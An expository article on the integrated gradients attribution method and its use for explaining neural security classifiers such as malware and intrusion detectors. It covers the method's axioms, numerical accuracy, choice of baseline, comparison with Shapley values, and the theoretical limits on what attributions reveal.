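# Integrated gradients: axioms, baselines and reliability in explaining security classifiers

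## What integrated gradients computes

Integrated gradients is a method for explaining individual predictions of a neural network. It gives each input feature, such as a pixel, a word or a byte of a file, a number called its attribution, which measures how much the feature contributed to the network's output. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced the method at Google in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) and applied it to image, text and chemistry models. The method requires no changes to the network and no extra training, only repeated calls to the gradient routine that deep-learning libraries already provide.

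Security researchers adopted the method within two years. Neural networks now sort programs into malicious and benign, flag vulnerable source code and search network traffic for intrusions. An analyst who receives an alert from such a security classifier often sees little more than a score. Attributions can point the analyst to the bytes or settings behind the score, and they can show a developer when the network relies on an accidental pattern in its training data. They are useful for either purpose only if they are faithful, meaning that they reflect what the network computes, whether or not they look sensible to a person.

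### The attribution problem and three gradient methods

Let F be the function the network computes. It takes n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), and returns one number F(x), such as the probability that a file is malware. An attribution method assigns each feature xᵢ a number aᵢ, which is that feature's contribution to F(x). The number is positive if the feature raised the score and negative if it lowered it.

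Sundararajan and colleagues measure each feature's contribution against a baseline, a second input x′ that represents the absence of a signal. For photographs, they use an all-black image. People reason similarly when they blame an event on a cause, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. The attributions must then explain the difference F(x) − F(x′). If a detector scores a file at 0.97 and the baseline at 0.02, the attributions divide 0.95 among the features, and another baseline can give a different division. *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* (Warnecke, Arp and colleagues, 2019) defines an explanation more loosely, as any vector of relevance values, one per feature, that accounts for the predicted label. This definition doesn't require a baseline, so it also includes methods without one, including the simplest method.

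That method is the plain gradient:

∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

The partial derivative of the output with respect to feature i, taken at the input x, measures how fast the output would change if xᵢ moved slightly and all other features stayed fixed. One backward pass through the network computes this derivative for all n features.

Gradient times input multiplies this by the value of the feature:

xᵢ × ∂F(x)/∂xᵢ

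The idea comes from linear models. If F(x) = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, the gradient for feature i is its weight wᵢ, and the product wᵢxᵢ is the amount that feature adds to the total. But a deep network is not linear, and its gradient at x describes its behaviour only near x.

Integrated gradients replaces the gradient at one point with an average over many:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ] dα

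As α runs from 0 to 1, the point x′ + α(x − x′) moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x. This line is the path. The integrand is the gradient for feature i at each point on the path, and because α covers an interval of length 1, the integral is the average of those gradients. The factor in front, xᵢ − x′ᵢ, is how far feature i moves from baseline to input. The formula therefore multiplies an average slope by a distance, as one would to calculate how far a road climbs.

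For a linear model, integrated gradients gives feature i an attribution of wᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ), which equals gradient times input when the baseline is zero. For any model, a feature whose value equals its baseline value gets an attribution of exactly zero, however steep the gradient. This matters a good deal in security data. Suppose an Android app does not request a certain permission and the baseline is all zeros. Integrated gradients gives that permission an attribution of zero, even though the plain gradient, which measures how the score would react if the app did request it, may be large.

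### Saturation

The case for averaging along a path rests on a failure of the plain gradient that Sundararajan and colleagues show with a network of one variable:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x)

Consider the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU(z), the most common non-linear building block of neural networks, equals z when z is positive and 0 otherwise, so f(x) equals x when x is below 1 and stays at 1 from x = 1 upwards. If the baseline is 0 and the input is 2, the output rises from 0 to 1, and the whole increase must be attributed to x because it is the only feature. But the function is flat at 2, so the plain gradient there is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. This flatness at the input is called saturation.

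Now the integral. The point a fraction α along the path is 2α. The slope there is 1 as long as 2α is less than 1, which holds for α between 0 and ½, and it is 0 for the rest of the path. The average slope is therefore ½, and

IG = (2 − 0) × ½ = 1,

which is the whole of f(2) − f(0).

A malware detector could end up in the same state. Let x₁ and x₂ record the presence of two suspicious function calls, either of which is enough to flag a file as malicious, and let the score be 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂). A file with both calls scores 1. Reducing either input slightly doesn't change the score, because the other call is enough on its own, so both plain gradients are 0. An analyst who relied on them would conclude that neither call mattered. Along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), the score rises until α = ½ and then stays flat, so integrated gradients gives each call ½.

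### The algorithm

A computer replaces the integral with a finite sum over m points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues use this version:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

In order, the steps are:

1. Choose the output to explain, such as the malware score.
2. Choose the baseline x′.
3. Build m interpolated inputs, at fractions 1/m, 2/m, … up to 1 of the way from x′ to x.
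4. Compute the gradient of the chosen output at each of them, and average the m gradients feature by feature.
5. Multiply each average by xᵢ − x′ᵢ.
6. Add up the attributions and compare the total with F(x) − F(x′). If the two differ too much, increase m and repeat.

Step 6 works because exact attributions must sum to that difference, a property that goes by the name of completeness.

Step 1 involves choosing which output to explain. Most classifiers first compute an unbounded raw score, the logit, and then convert it into a probability with a sigmoid or softmax function. The 2017 definition has F return a value between 0 and 1. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) uses the logit instead, to avoid saturation. The slope of a sigmoid at probability p is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a confident detection shrinks every input gradient about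 250-fold relative to p = 0.5. This doesn't change how the plain gradient ranks features, because all of them shrink by the same factor. With integrated gradients, the choice of output can change the ranking. If the output is the probability, the average gives most weight to the part of the path where the probability changes, which raises the attributions of features active there relative to the others. Logit and probability attributions also have different units, so they can't be compared directly.

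### How many steps

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of its target. They needed 100 to 1,000 steps for a translation system and said this was because the network was highly non-linear.

A small function shows where the error comes from. Let f(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1). The gradient for x₁ is x₂, and at fraction α of the path x₂ equals α. The exact attribution is the average of α between 0 and 1, which is 0.5, and by symmetry x₂ gets 0.5 too. (Gradient times input gives each feature 1, a total of 2 for an output of 1.) The formula above samples each small interval at its right-hand end, where α is largest, and so it overshoots:

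(1/m) × (1/m + 2/m + … + m/m) = (m + 1)/(2m)

With 10 steps this comes to 0.55 per feature and a total of 1.10, a gap of 10%. With 20 steps the gap is 5%, and with 50 steps each feature gets 0.51. Sampling the middle of each interval removes the error here, even with a single step, because the gradient is linear in α, so the overestimate in one half of each interval cancels the underestimate in the other.

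*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) gives a general error bound for Riemann sums that sample one end of each interval. With m equal steps, the error of the average gradient is at most about M/(2m), where M is the fastest rate at which the gradient changes along the path. For x₁x₂, M is 1, so the bound is 0.05 for 10 steps and 0.01 for 50, exactly the errors above. Doubling the steps halves the error. The midpoint rule's error shrinks faster, but only on smooth functions, and networks built from ReLUs have kinks. If the input in the saturation example is 3 instead of 2, ten midpoints give 0.9 when the correct value is 1, because the kink falls inside an interval and the sum treats that whole interval as either sloped or flat.

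*A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (Feng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes networks for processing graphs that avoid this numerical error by using polynomials in place of ReLUs. The gradient along the path is then a polynomial of known degree, so a fixed set of well-placed points integrates it exactly. The paper's four-block network needs eight points. Ordinary integrated gradients on the same networks scored almost identically in the paper's tests of explanation quality, so numerical error can mostly be controlled by using enough steps.

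The same paper proves that the gap in the sum check equals the numerical error of the integral as a whole. Errors in individual features can cancel, so a small gap doesn't guarantee that each attribution is accurate. An example is f = x₁²/2 − x₂²/2 + x₃, again from all zeros to all ones. The exact attributions are ½, −½ and 1. Approximating the integral with a single step, evaluated at the input, gives 1, −1 and 1. The total is exactly right, but the first two attributions are double their true values. Rerunning the calculation with more steps and checking whether the individual attributions change makes the check more reliable.

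*Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) made both checks on an image classifier, for a finer calculation that splits the output among routes through the network. The gap in the sum started below 1% at 8 steps. By 64 steps the individual contributions had settled too, with errors at least a hundred times smaller than a typical contribution. Language models can require far more computation. *XU-RS* (2026) used 512 points for each of 123 baselines and 2,048 for each of five others, a total of 73,216 gradient evaluations. Security studies typically use far fewer steps. Warnecke and colleagues used 64 on three of their classifiers and 256 on the fourth, whose inputs have many more dimensions per token. *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection* (Perasso, Lozza and colleagues, 2025) used 50 on two detectors that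 read raw bytes, and reports no sum check. Fifty may well be enough for those networks, but the 2017 advice was to verify it.

### What security classifiers take as input

The formulas assume that each feature is a number that can vary continuously. Photographs nearly fit this assumption, but security data often do not, and the fit varies by classifier type.

Drebin+, an Android malware detector that Warnecke and colleagues rebuilt from earlier work, takes as input a vector of thousands of zeros and ones. Each position stands for one possible property of an app: a permission it requests, a piece of hardware it needs, a suspicious function call or a network address in its code. The gradient exists at every point, but the path passes through fractional inputs, such as 0.3 of a permission, that the network was not trained on.

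Mimicus+, a detector of malicious PDF documents, starts from 135 features of a document's structure, such as the number of pages, fonts and embedded scripts. These counts could be used as ordinary numbers, but the system first converts them to binary values. An attribution for the script count therefore applies to a yes-or-no version of that count.

Intrusion detectors usually work on flow statistics. *A Feature-Rich Embedded NIDS with eBPF/XDP* (Wu et al., 2026) defines a flow as a sequence of packets with the same source and destination addresses, source and destination ports, and protocol. The open-source tool CICFlowMeter condenses each flow into about 80 numbers. *DeepWeave* (2026) feeds its flow model 79 of them: packet counts, packet sizes and gaps between packets in each direction, counts of the control flags in packet headers, and active and idle times. Older datasets also include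 categorical features. NSL-KDD, for example, has a field for the network service, such as web or file transfer. *A Comparative Analysis of DNN-based White-Box Explainable AI Methods in Network Security* (2025) ran integrated gradients on NSL-KDD and other datasets.

For flow statistics, the plain gradient depends on the units. If a flow's duration is recorded in milliseconds instead of seconds and the network is adjusted to match, the gradient for duration becomes 1,000 times smaller, which may move the feature from the top of the ranking to the bottom. The integrated gradients attribution stays the same because the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ becomes 1,000 times larger.

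Raw bytes are the hardest case. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, built MalConv, a network that reads a Windows program as a plain sequence of up to about two million bytes. Much of the work on explaining malware detectors uses it, and later byte-level detectors, whose history *Bytes to Threats* (2026) follows from convolutional networks to Transformers, descend from it. A file passes through MalConv as follows:

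- An embedding layer looks up each byte in a table and replaces it with a vector of eight learned numbers.
- A set of 128 convolutional filters, each a detector for one learned pattern, scans the file in windows of 500 bytes, moving 500 bytes at a time. A second convolution acts as a gate that scales each response up or down.
- Global max-pooling keeps, for each filter, only the strongest response anywhere in the file.
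- A fully connected layer turns the 128 surviving numbers into a probability of malware.

Because of the pooling step, at most 128 windows reach the output for any one input. Together they cover at most 64,000 bytes, or about 3% of a two-megabyte file, and the plain gradient is zero everywhere else. The window that pooling selects for a filter can change along a path, so integrated gradients may spread its attributions over more of the file.

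MalConv also needs inputs of a fixed length, so it cuts off longer files at the limit (two megabytes originally, one in a widely used public version) and pads shorter ones. Demetrio, Biggio and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Vulnerabilities of Deep Learning to Adversarial Malware Binaries*, give the padding value as 256. Real bytes run from 0 to 255, so 256 can't be confused with file content, and the lookup table has 257 entries, as *Adversarial EXEmples* (2020) notes. The version in *Functionality-preserving Black-box Optimization of Adversarial Windows Malware* (2020) instead pads with 0 and shifts every real byte up by one. A "baseline of zeros" is therefore an empty file if the padding value is 0, but a file full of real zero bytes if it is 256, and anyone comparing results needs to know which padding value was used. Demetrio and colleagues, and Perasso and colleagues after them,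 use the empty file as their baseline.

Other classifiers take sequences of tokens as input. DAMD, an Android malware detector, uses the sequence of an app's opcodes (the codes for its elementary instructions). The largest samples have more than half a million opcodes. VulDeePecker, which looks for vulnerabilities in C and C++ code, cuts the code into short snippets and replaces variable and function names with neutral labels. It then trims or pads each snippet to 50 tokens and represents each token as an embedding of 200 numbers.

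### From embeddings back to bytes and tokens

A byte's value is a label, and adjacent values can have opposite meanings. In the machine code of ordinary PCs, 0x74 (116) is a jump if two values are equal, and 0x75 (117) is a jump if they are not. Raff and colleagues chose an embedding because feeding in the raw values would have implied that nearby bytes are similar. With an embedding, there is also no derivative with respect to the byte, because the lookup table has no entries between 116 and 117 and its output jumps from one entry to the next.

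The embedding vectors are ordinary real numbers, however, and everything after the lookup is differentiable, so the calculation starts from these vectors. For byte i of a file, the path runs from the eight numbers of the padding value to the eight numbers of the actual byte, and the formula applies to each of the eight coordinates separately. The points in between do not correspond to any byte. Where a short file already contains padding, the input equals the baseline and the attribution is zero. For a file of d bytes, the result is a table with d rows and 8 columns, which means more than eight million attributions for the version of MalConv with one-megabyte input. VulDeePecker has 200 numbers per token, so a snippet of 50 tokens gets 50 × 200 = 10,000 attributions.

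Nobody can interpret a single coordinate of a byte's embedding, so the natural step is to add up each row of attributions, which gives one number per byte. Feng and colleagues point out that adding attributions across the features of a graph's nodes preserves the total. The same holds here, so the byte scores still add up to F(x) − F(x′). *Attribution-Driven Explainable Intrusion Detection with Encoder-Based Large Language Models* (2026) adds a further step because its detector is a language model that reads flow statistics written out as text. The method first combines the embedding coordinates into a score per token, then traces the tokens back to the flow feature they spell out.

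Demetrio and colleagues take the mean of each row. This gives the same signs and ranking as the sum, but the values for a file add up to an eighth of the change in score, so a reader must multiply them by eight before applying the sum check.

Perasso and colleagues instead square all the attributions in a region of the file, add the squares, and divide by the same quantity for the whole file. Squaring discards the sign, so evidence for malware and evidence against it count alike. A byte whose coordinates have attributions of 0.5 and −0.5 contributes nothing to the score on balance but adds 0.5 to the sum of squares, while a byte with 0.2 and 0.2 contributes 0.4 but adds only 0.08. Squaring also gives more weight to attribution concentrated in a few large values. If one region has a hundred values of 0.01, they add up to 1 and their squares add up to 0.01. If another has a single value of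 0.5, its square is 0.25. The first region contributes twice as much to the score but receives a twenty-fifth of the weight. The percentages Perasso and colleagues report for the code section or the file header therefore cannot be read as shares of the malware score. Nor can they be compared with the percentages that Demetrio and colleagues obtained by adding signed values, even for the same network and baseline.

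## What the axioms prove and what they leave open

Averaging gradients along a straight line is one of many ways to divide a score among features. Sundararajan and colleagues justified their choice with axioms, properties that any reasonable division should have, because they could not think of an experiment that would separate errors in the attributions from other problems. If blanking out an image's top-ranked pixels hardly changes the score, for example, the attributions may be wrong, the network may behave oddly, or the blanked image may be so unlike the training data that its score means little. An axiom concerns only the method, and a proof that the method satisfies it covers every network that meets the proof's conditions.

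### Six axioms

- *Sensitivity(a)*: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature only, and their outputs differ, that feature gets a non-zero attribution. For example, if adding one permission to an otherwise empty app raises its score from 0.1 to 0.6, the permission can't get zero.
- *Sensitivity(b)*, also known as dummy: a feature that the function ignores gets zero. In F(x₁, x₂) = x₁², this applies to x₂.
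- *Implementation invariance*: two networks that give the same output for every possible input get the same attributions. A network that computes 2(x₁ + x₂) and one that computes 2x₁ + 2x₂ are such a pair.
- *Completeness*: the attributions sum to F(x) − F(x′), the property behind the sum check.
- *Linearity*: the attributions for a weighted sum of two networks are the same weighted sum of their separate attributions. If a detector averages two networks, and a byte gets 0.4 in one and 0.2 in the other, it gets 0.3 in the average.
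- *Symmetry preservation*: if swapping two features never changes the output, and the two have equal values in the input and equal values in the baseline, they get equal attributions. In a sigmoid of x₁ + x₂, with input (1, 1) and baseline (0, 0), each feature gets half.

Integrated gradients satisfies all six axioms. Implementation invariance holds because the method uses only the gradient of F, which depends on the function and not on the network's internal layout. If F ignores a feature, the derivative for that feature is zero along the whole path, and so is the integral. Linearity follows because differentiation and integration are both linear. Two interchangeable features that start and end at the same values stay equal along the straight line, so their derivatives match and they receive equal attributions. Sensitivity(a) follows from completeness, since features that don't differ from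 the baseline get zero and the one that does gets the whole change in output.

The proof of completeness takes two steps of calculus. Write g(α) = F(x′ + α(x − x′)) for the output at fraction α of the path. By the chain rule, the rate at which g changes is the sum of each feature's speed times its partial derivative:

g′(α) = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from 0 to 1. On the right, term i becomes IGᵢ(x). On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives

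∫₀¹ g′(α) dα = g(1) − g(0) = F(x) − F(x′),

so the attributions sum to the change in output.

This argument needs the partial derivatives to exist at almost every point of the path. They may not exist at the kinks of a ReLU network, but a path usually crosses these at isolated points, which do not affect the integral. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) gives an exception, the function max(x₁, x₂) on the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). The two features are equal at every point of this path, so neither partial derivative exists there and integrated gradients is undefined.

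Software returns attributions anyway, but they can depend on how the function is written. The maximum equals both ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + x₂ and ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + x₁. Deep-learning libraries usually take the slope of ReLU at zero to be 0, so the first formula produces attributions of (0, 1) and the second (1, 0), which breaks implementation invariance. Similar ties can arise in MalConv, whose pooling step keeps only the strongest response to each filter. If a file contains two identical 500-byte windows, their responses are equal at every point of the path, and a pooling routine that passes the gradient to only one window gives the other no attribution.

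### Two networks that compute the same function

The plain gradient is implementation-invariant but violates sensitivity(a), because a saturated network has zero gradient for a feature that raised the output from 0 to 1. LRP and DeepLIFT avoid this problem by passing the output score backwards through the layers. At each ReLU, DeepLIFT replaces the derivative with the change in the unit's output from its baseline value divided by the change in its input, which can be nonzero even where the derivative is zero.

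The ratios fail elsewhere, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with two small networks:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂))

The inner expressions differ only when x₁ is below 1, and there the outer ReLU sets both outputs to 0, so the networks compute the same function. Both give 1 at the input (3, 1) and 0 at the baseline (0, 0).

DeepLIFT gives x₁ and x₂ attributions of (1.5, −0.5) in f and (2, −1) in g. In f, the inner expression rises from −1 to 1 while the output rises from 0 to 1, so the ratio at the outer ReLU is ½. Feature x₁ raises the inner expression by 3 and x₂ lowers it by 1, and each attribution is half of that change. In g, the inner expression and the output both rise from 0 to 1, so the ratio is 1 and the attributions equal the features' contributions to the inner expression. LRP's results also differ between the two networks.

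Integrated gradients gives (1.5, −0.5) for both. Along the path (3α, α), the output is 0 until α = ½, then has slope 1 in x₁ and −1 in x₂. The attributions are therefore 3 × ½ = 1.5 and 1 × (−½) = −0.5.

Sundararajan and colleagues trace the failure to the chain rule, which holds for derivatives but not, in general, for ratios of finite changes. The rule does hold for their printed formula, because it has a single intermediate quantity and the ratios cancel. It fails when several inputs meet in one unit, as they do here. This matters in practice because training can arrive at either set of weights by chance, and an analyst would then get different explanations of identical behaviour.

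Implementation invariance covers only networks that give the same output for every possible input, including inputs that never occur. Two malware detectors may give the same output for every real program and still differ on the artificial inputs between the baseline and a program. Integrated gradients can then produce different explanations for their identical verdicts without violating the axiom.

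### Path methods and the uniqueness claim

The axioms would be a weak reason to choose integrated gradients if many other methods also satisfied them. Sundararajan and colleagues therefore argued that the method is unique, with reasoning taken from economics.

Integrated gradients uses the same formula as the Aumann–Shapley method for sharing costs, which goes back to a 1974 book by Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley. Suppose several towns share a water system and must divide the cost of meeting their demands. The method increases all demands in proportion from zero to their full level and charges each town, per unit of water, the average marginal cost of its water along the way. In integrated gradients, features replace the towns, the network's output replaces the cost, and the baseline replaces zero demand.

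Demands could also grow along another route, for instance one town after another. Each route γ(α) from the baseline to the input defines its own attribution method:

∫₀¹ [∂F(γ(α))/∂xᵢ] × γᵢ′(α) dα

Here γᵢ′(α) is the rate at which feature i changes along the path. These are the path methods, and integrated gradients is the one with a straight path. The completeness proof works for all of them because it uses only the path's endpoints. They also all satisfy implementation invariance, linearity and sensitivity(b).

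Eric Friedman proved a theorem about cost sharing in 2004, and Sundararajan and colleagues read it as showing that path methods are the only ones that always satisfy these four axioms. They then proved that the straight line is the only path that preserves symmetry. The product x₁x₂ shows how another path can fail. If a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) raises x₁ first, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂, which is still 0, so x₁ gets an attribution of 0. When x₂ then rises, the derivative with respect to x₂ is x₁, which is now 1, so x₂ gets an attribution of 1. The two features are interchangeable, but their attributions differ because x₂ rose last. The general proof constructs a function of this kind for any path on which one of two matching features runs ahead of the other.

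### Repairs to the uniqueness claim

Both steps have gaps. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) re-examined Friedman's assumptions in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method*. Friedman's theorem covers costs that never fall when demand rises and charges that are never negative. A neural network's output can fall as a feature grows, which breaks the first condition, and completeness then forces some attributions to be negative.

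The difference matters because it allows paths that turn back on themselves. For x₁x₂, such a path could go once around the unit square, from (0, 0) through (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1) back to (0, 0), and then through (1, 0) to (1, 1). Feature x₁ gets 0 for rising twice while x₂ is 0, and −1 for falling once while x₂ is 1. Feature x₂ gets 2 for rising twice while x₁ is 1. The total of 1 is correct and the method satisfies all four axioms, but x₁ gets −1 for an increase that can never lower the output. Friedman's theorem covers only monotone paths, where no feature turns back, and no average of such paths can produce this result. The claim in the 2017 paper is therefore false as it stands. Its remark that completeness implies sensitivity(a) also requires monotone paths, as Lundstrom and colleagues point out.

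Another axiom, non-decreasing positivity, repairs the first step. It requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from their baseline values towards their input values. For smooth functions, a method satisfies completeness, linearity, sensitivity(b) and this axiom if and only if it averages over monotone paths. The proof adds a steep linear function to F so that the sum never decreases, applies Friedman's theorem, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear part. The result extends to networks with ReLU and max units, provided that the kinks occupy a negligible part of the paths. In 2022, it was still an open question whether the original axioms allow anything besides averages over paths, monotone or not.

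In 2021, Miguel Lerma and Mirtha Lucas found a smaller gap in the second step. Symmetry preservation applies only to features with equal baseline values and equal input values, so a method could take the straight line in those cases and a curve in all others, and still satisfy the axiom.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn close this gap and give four sets of axioms, each of which only integrated gradients satisfies.

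- *Among monotone path methods*, symmetry preservation and affine scale invariance are enough. Affine scale invariance means that a change of units or of zero point, such as Fahrenheit to Celsius, leaves the attributions unchanged. Rescaling can turn any baseline and input that differ in every feature into (0, …, 0) and (1, …, 1). There all features have matching values, so symmetry forces a straight line.
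- *Among all methods that use a baseline*, the second set consists of linearity, completeness, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. Under proportionality, if the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero, attributions are proportional to the feature values. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), integrated gradients divides the total of 216 into 180 and 36.
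- *A third set* replaces scale invariance and proportionality with sensitivity(b) and symmetric monotonicity: if one feature's slope is everywhere at least as large as another's, even in a different model, its attribution per unit of change must be at least as large too. Smooth functions need no further axiom, while ReLU networks need either non-decreasing positivity or a version of the slope condition that tolerates kinks.
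- *The fourth* starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, integrated gradients gives x₁ a share of 100/101 and x₂ a share of 1/101, in line with the exponents. If a method follows this rule and behaves continuously under polynomial approximation, it must be integrated gradients. This set covers smooth functions only.

These theorems are sound, but they rest on more specialised axioms than the 2017 argument did. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that proportionality seems more natural for sharing costs than for explaining networks, and they doubt that a single best attribution method exists. Affine scale invariance covers a change from seconds to milliseconds but not a change to logarithms, which are a common way to feed packet or byte counts into a detector. For example, if the score is x₁x₂, the baseline is (1, 1) and the input is (4, 2), integrated gradients gives 4.5 and 2.5 on the raw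 values. If the network instead takes base-2 logarithms as its inputs and computes the same score from them, the attributions are about 4.67 and 2.33, because a straight path in the logarithms is curved in the raw values.

### Shapley values divide the score differently

The Shapley value, the best-known alternative to integrated gradients, satisfies most of the same axioms and also comes from the theory of cost sharing. It switches features one at a time from their baseline values to their input values, measures how much each switch changes the output, and averages these changes over all possible orders. Economists call the version with a single baseline Shapley–Shubik. It too is an average over monotone paths, one for each order.

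Sundararajan and colleagues compare integrated gradients with Shapley–Shubik on min(x₁, x₂), with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). The output rises from 0 to 1. On the straight path (α, 3α), x₁ is the smaller value, so the gradient is (1, 0) throughout and integrated gradients gives (1, 0). Shapley–Shubik averages over the two orders in which the variables can switch from baseline to input. The minimum stays at 0 until the second variable switches, so that variable is credited with the whole increase. Each variable is second in one of the two orders, so the average is (½, ½).

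The 2017 paper calls the preference for either result somewhat subjective. Each result fits a different way of changing the inputs. A small increase in x₁ would raise the output, while a small increase in x₂ would not change it, which fits (1, 0). Setting either feature back to 0 would reduce the score to 0, which fits equal shares. An analyst who ignored x₂ because its attribution is 0 would miss a feature without which the detector would not have fired.

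Sundararajan and Najmi (2020), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, set out how the two methods are related. Cut each feature's change into m small steps, treat every step as a separate player and compute Shapley values. As m grows, a random order of all these steps stays closer and closer to the straight line, and for smooth functions the result approaches integrated gradients. (Their own example with a minimum, at the input (5, 1), lists Shapley attributions of 2.5 and −1.5, but their definition gives ½ each.)

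The Shapley value and integrated gradients each violate an axiom that the other satisfies. The Shapley value violates proportionality. For (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), it gives attributions of 170 and 46, which aren't proportional to 5 and 1. Integrated gradients violates demand monotonicity, which requires that if the output never falls as a feature grows, raising that feature doesn't lower its attribution. In min(x₁, x₂) with x₁ fixed at 1, raising x₂ from 0.9 to 3 raises the output from 0.9 to 1 but lowers the attribution of x₂ from 0.9 to 0, because x₂ is no longer the smaller value.

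Sundararajan and Najmi also claimed that integrated gradients is the unique method satisfying a set of axioms that includes proportionality. Lundstrom and colleagues found the same gap in this argument as in the 2017 one. Adding non-decreasing positivity as an axiom closes the gap.

The choice between integrated gradients and the Shapley value often depends on how much computation each needs. The Shapley value averages over all n! orders of n features, and a single order takes n runs of the network, or about a million for a one-megabyte file with one feature per byte. Integrated gradients usually needs a few hundred gradient calls, but it can't explain tree ensembles, which have no useful gradient. The Shapley value also requires running the network on mixtures of input and baseline that may be off-distribution.

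Uniqueness theorems for the Shapley value also leave choices open, such as how to represent missing features. One version of SHAP, a family of explanation methods that use Shapley values, averages the model's output over data that match the known features. Sundararajan and Najmi tried it on a linear model of diabetes progression that used only three of its ten variables. The other seven still got non-zero attributions because they were correlated with those three.

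### What users cannot infer from the attributions

People usually read an attribution to predict how a model behaves. A malware author wants to know which change would lower the score, and a developer wants to know whether the network reacts to a compiler's signature that it should ignore. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that one cannot in general answer such questions using attributions from complete and linear methods, including integrated gradients and SHAP.

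Their linearity condition is mild. It requires that when the output is a sum of single-feature functions, each feature gets the same attribution it would get from its own function alone. They also assume that the baseline lies outside the neighbourhood the user asks about, as an all-zero baseline normally does. Finally, they assume that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near the input with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere, which ReLU networks of moderate size can do.

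Integrated gradients can give a feature the same attribution in two models that respond to it in opposite ways at the input. Suppose two models have a single feature x, with baseline 0 and input 1, and both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input. Model A rises steadily with slope ½. Model B climbs to 0.7 at x = 0.8 and then falls with slope −1, reaching 0.5 at x = 1. By completeness, the feature's attribution is 0.5 in both models. At x = 1, however, a small increase in the feature raises A's output and lowers B's, a difference that the plain gradients (½ and −1) show and the attribution does not.

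Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for any behaviour near the input and any number φ, some model in the class behaves that way and gives the feature an attribution of φ. Suppose a user has a rule for deciding from the attribution whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. The theorem limits the sum of the rule's worst-case success rates, one for models whose output rises and one for models whose output falls, to at most 1, which a coin toss achieves. A positive attribution therefore does not imply that increasing the feature will increase the score, and a zero attribution does not imply that the score does not depend on the feature.

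A worst case over all models may be far from typical, so Bilodeau and colleagues also study averages over the family axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a normal distribution and the input at 1. For certain baselines, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope in 25% to 50% of the models. The result requires the average of xⁿ over the baseline to lie between ½ and 1, which excludes the common baseline of 0. With a baseline of 0 and n = 2, the attribution is a − 1 and the slope is 2a − 1, so the signs disagree when a lies between ½ and 1. This happens about 15% of the time, which is still too often for anyone who needs to know the direction of an effect.

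They then trained ten networks to similar accuracy on each of eight standard tabular and image datasets. They moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attributions predicted the network's response. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. This matters because the theorem alone doesn't settle whether training favours well-behaved functions. None of the datasets contained security data, and the test covered small changes to a feature, not its deletion.

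Complete and linear methods still give the right answer for linear models. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that the plain gradient is reliable for very small changes. For everything else, they recommend running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For example, a developer who wants to know how a PDF detector reacts to the number of embedded scripts can vary that number and see how the scores change, without using attribution.

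*Sum-of-Parts* (2023), a paper on networks that explain their predictions through groups of features, replies to Bilodeau and colleagues. It treats it as unsurprising that a list of attributions, which amounts to a linear summary, cannot capture a highly non-linear model. Its own theorems show that single-feature attributions already fail on very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and it proposes attributions for whole groups instead. It also criticises Bilodeau and colleagues for offering no clear direction. This is only partly fair, since they recommend direct queries and their family axⁿ − x is hardly complex. But querying one feature at a time does not solve the problem of correlated features, and group attributions might.

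The impossibility theorem limits what a user can infer about other inputs from an integrated gradients attribution. The method still satisfies completeness and linearity, and its attributions correctly account for the change in the model's output from baseline to input. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in their survey *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, wrongly summarise the theorem as a proof that no method can satisfy a small set of reasonable axioms at once.

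### Questions outside the axioms

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues assumes features that vary continuously, or at least take more than a few values. Many security features are only present or absent, and the natural question is how the output changes when one is removed, which completeness does not determine. For example, the detector x₁x₂ fires only if two function calls both occur, while the saturated detector 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂) fires if either does. For a file with both calls and a baseline of zeros, integrated gradients gives (½, ½) for both detectors. Yet removing one call drops the first detector's score from 1 to 0 and leaves the second's at 1. The attributions are the same because they divide the total change in score between the features without recording how the features interact, a limit that Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge.

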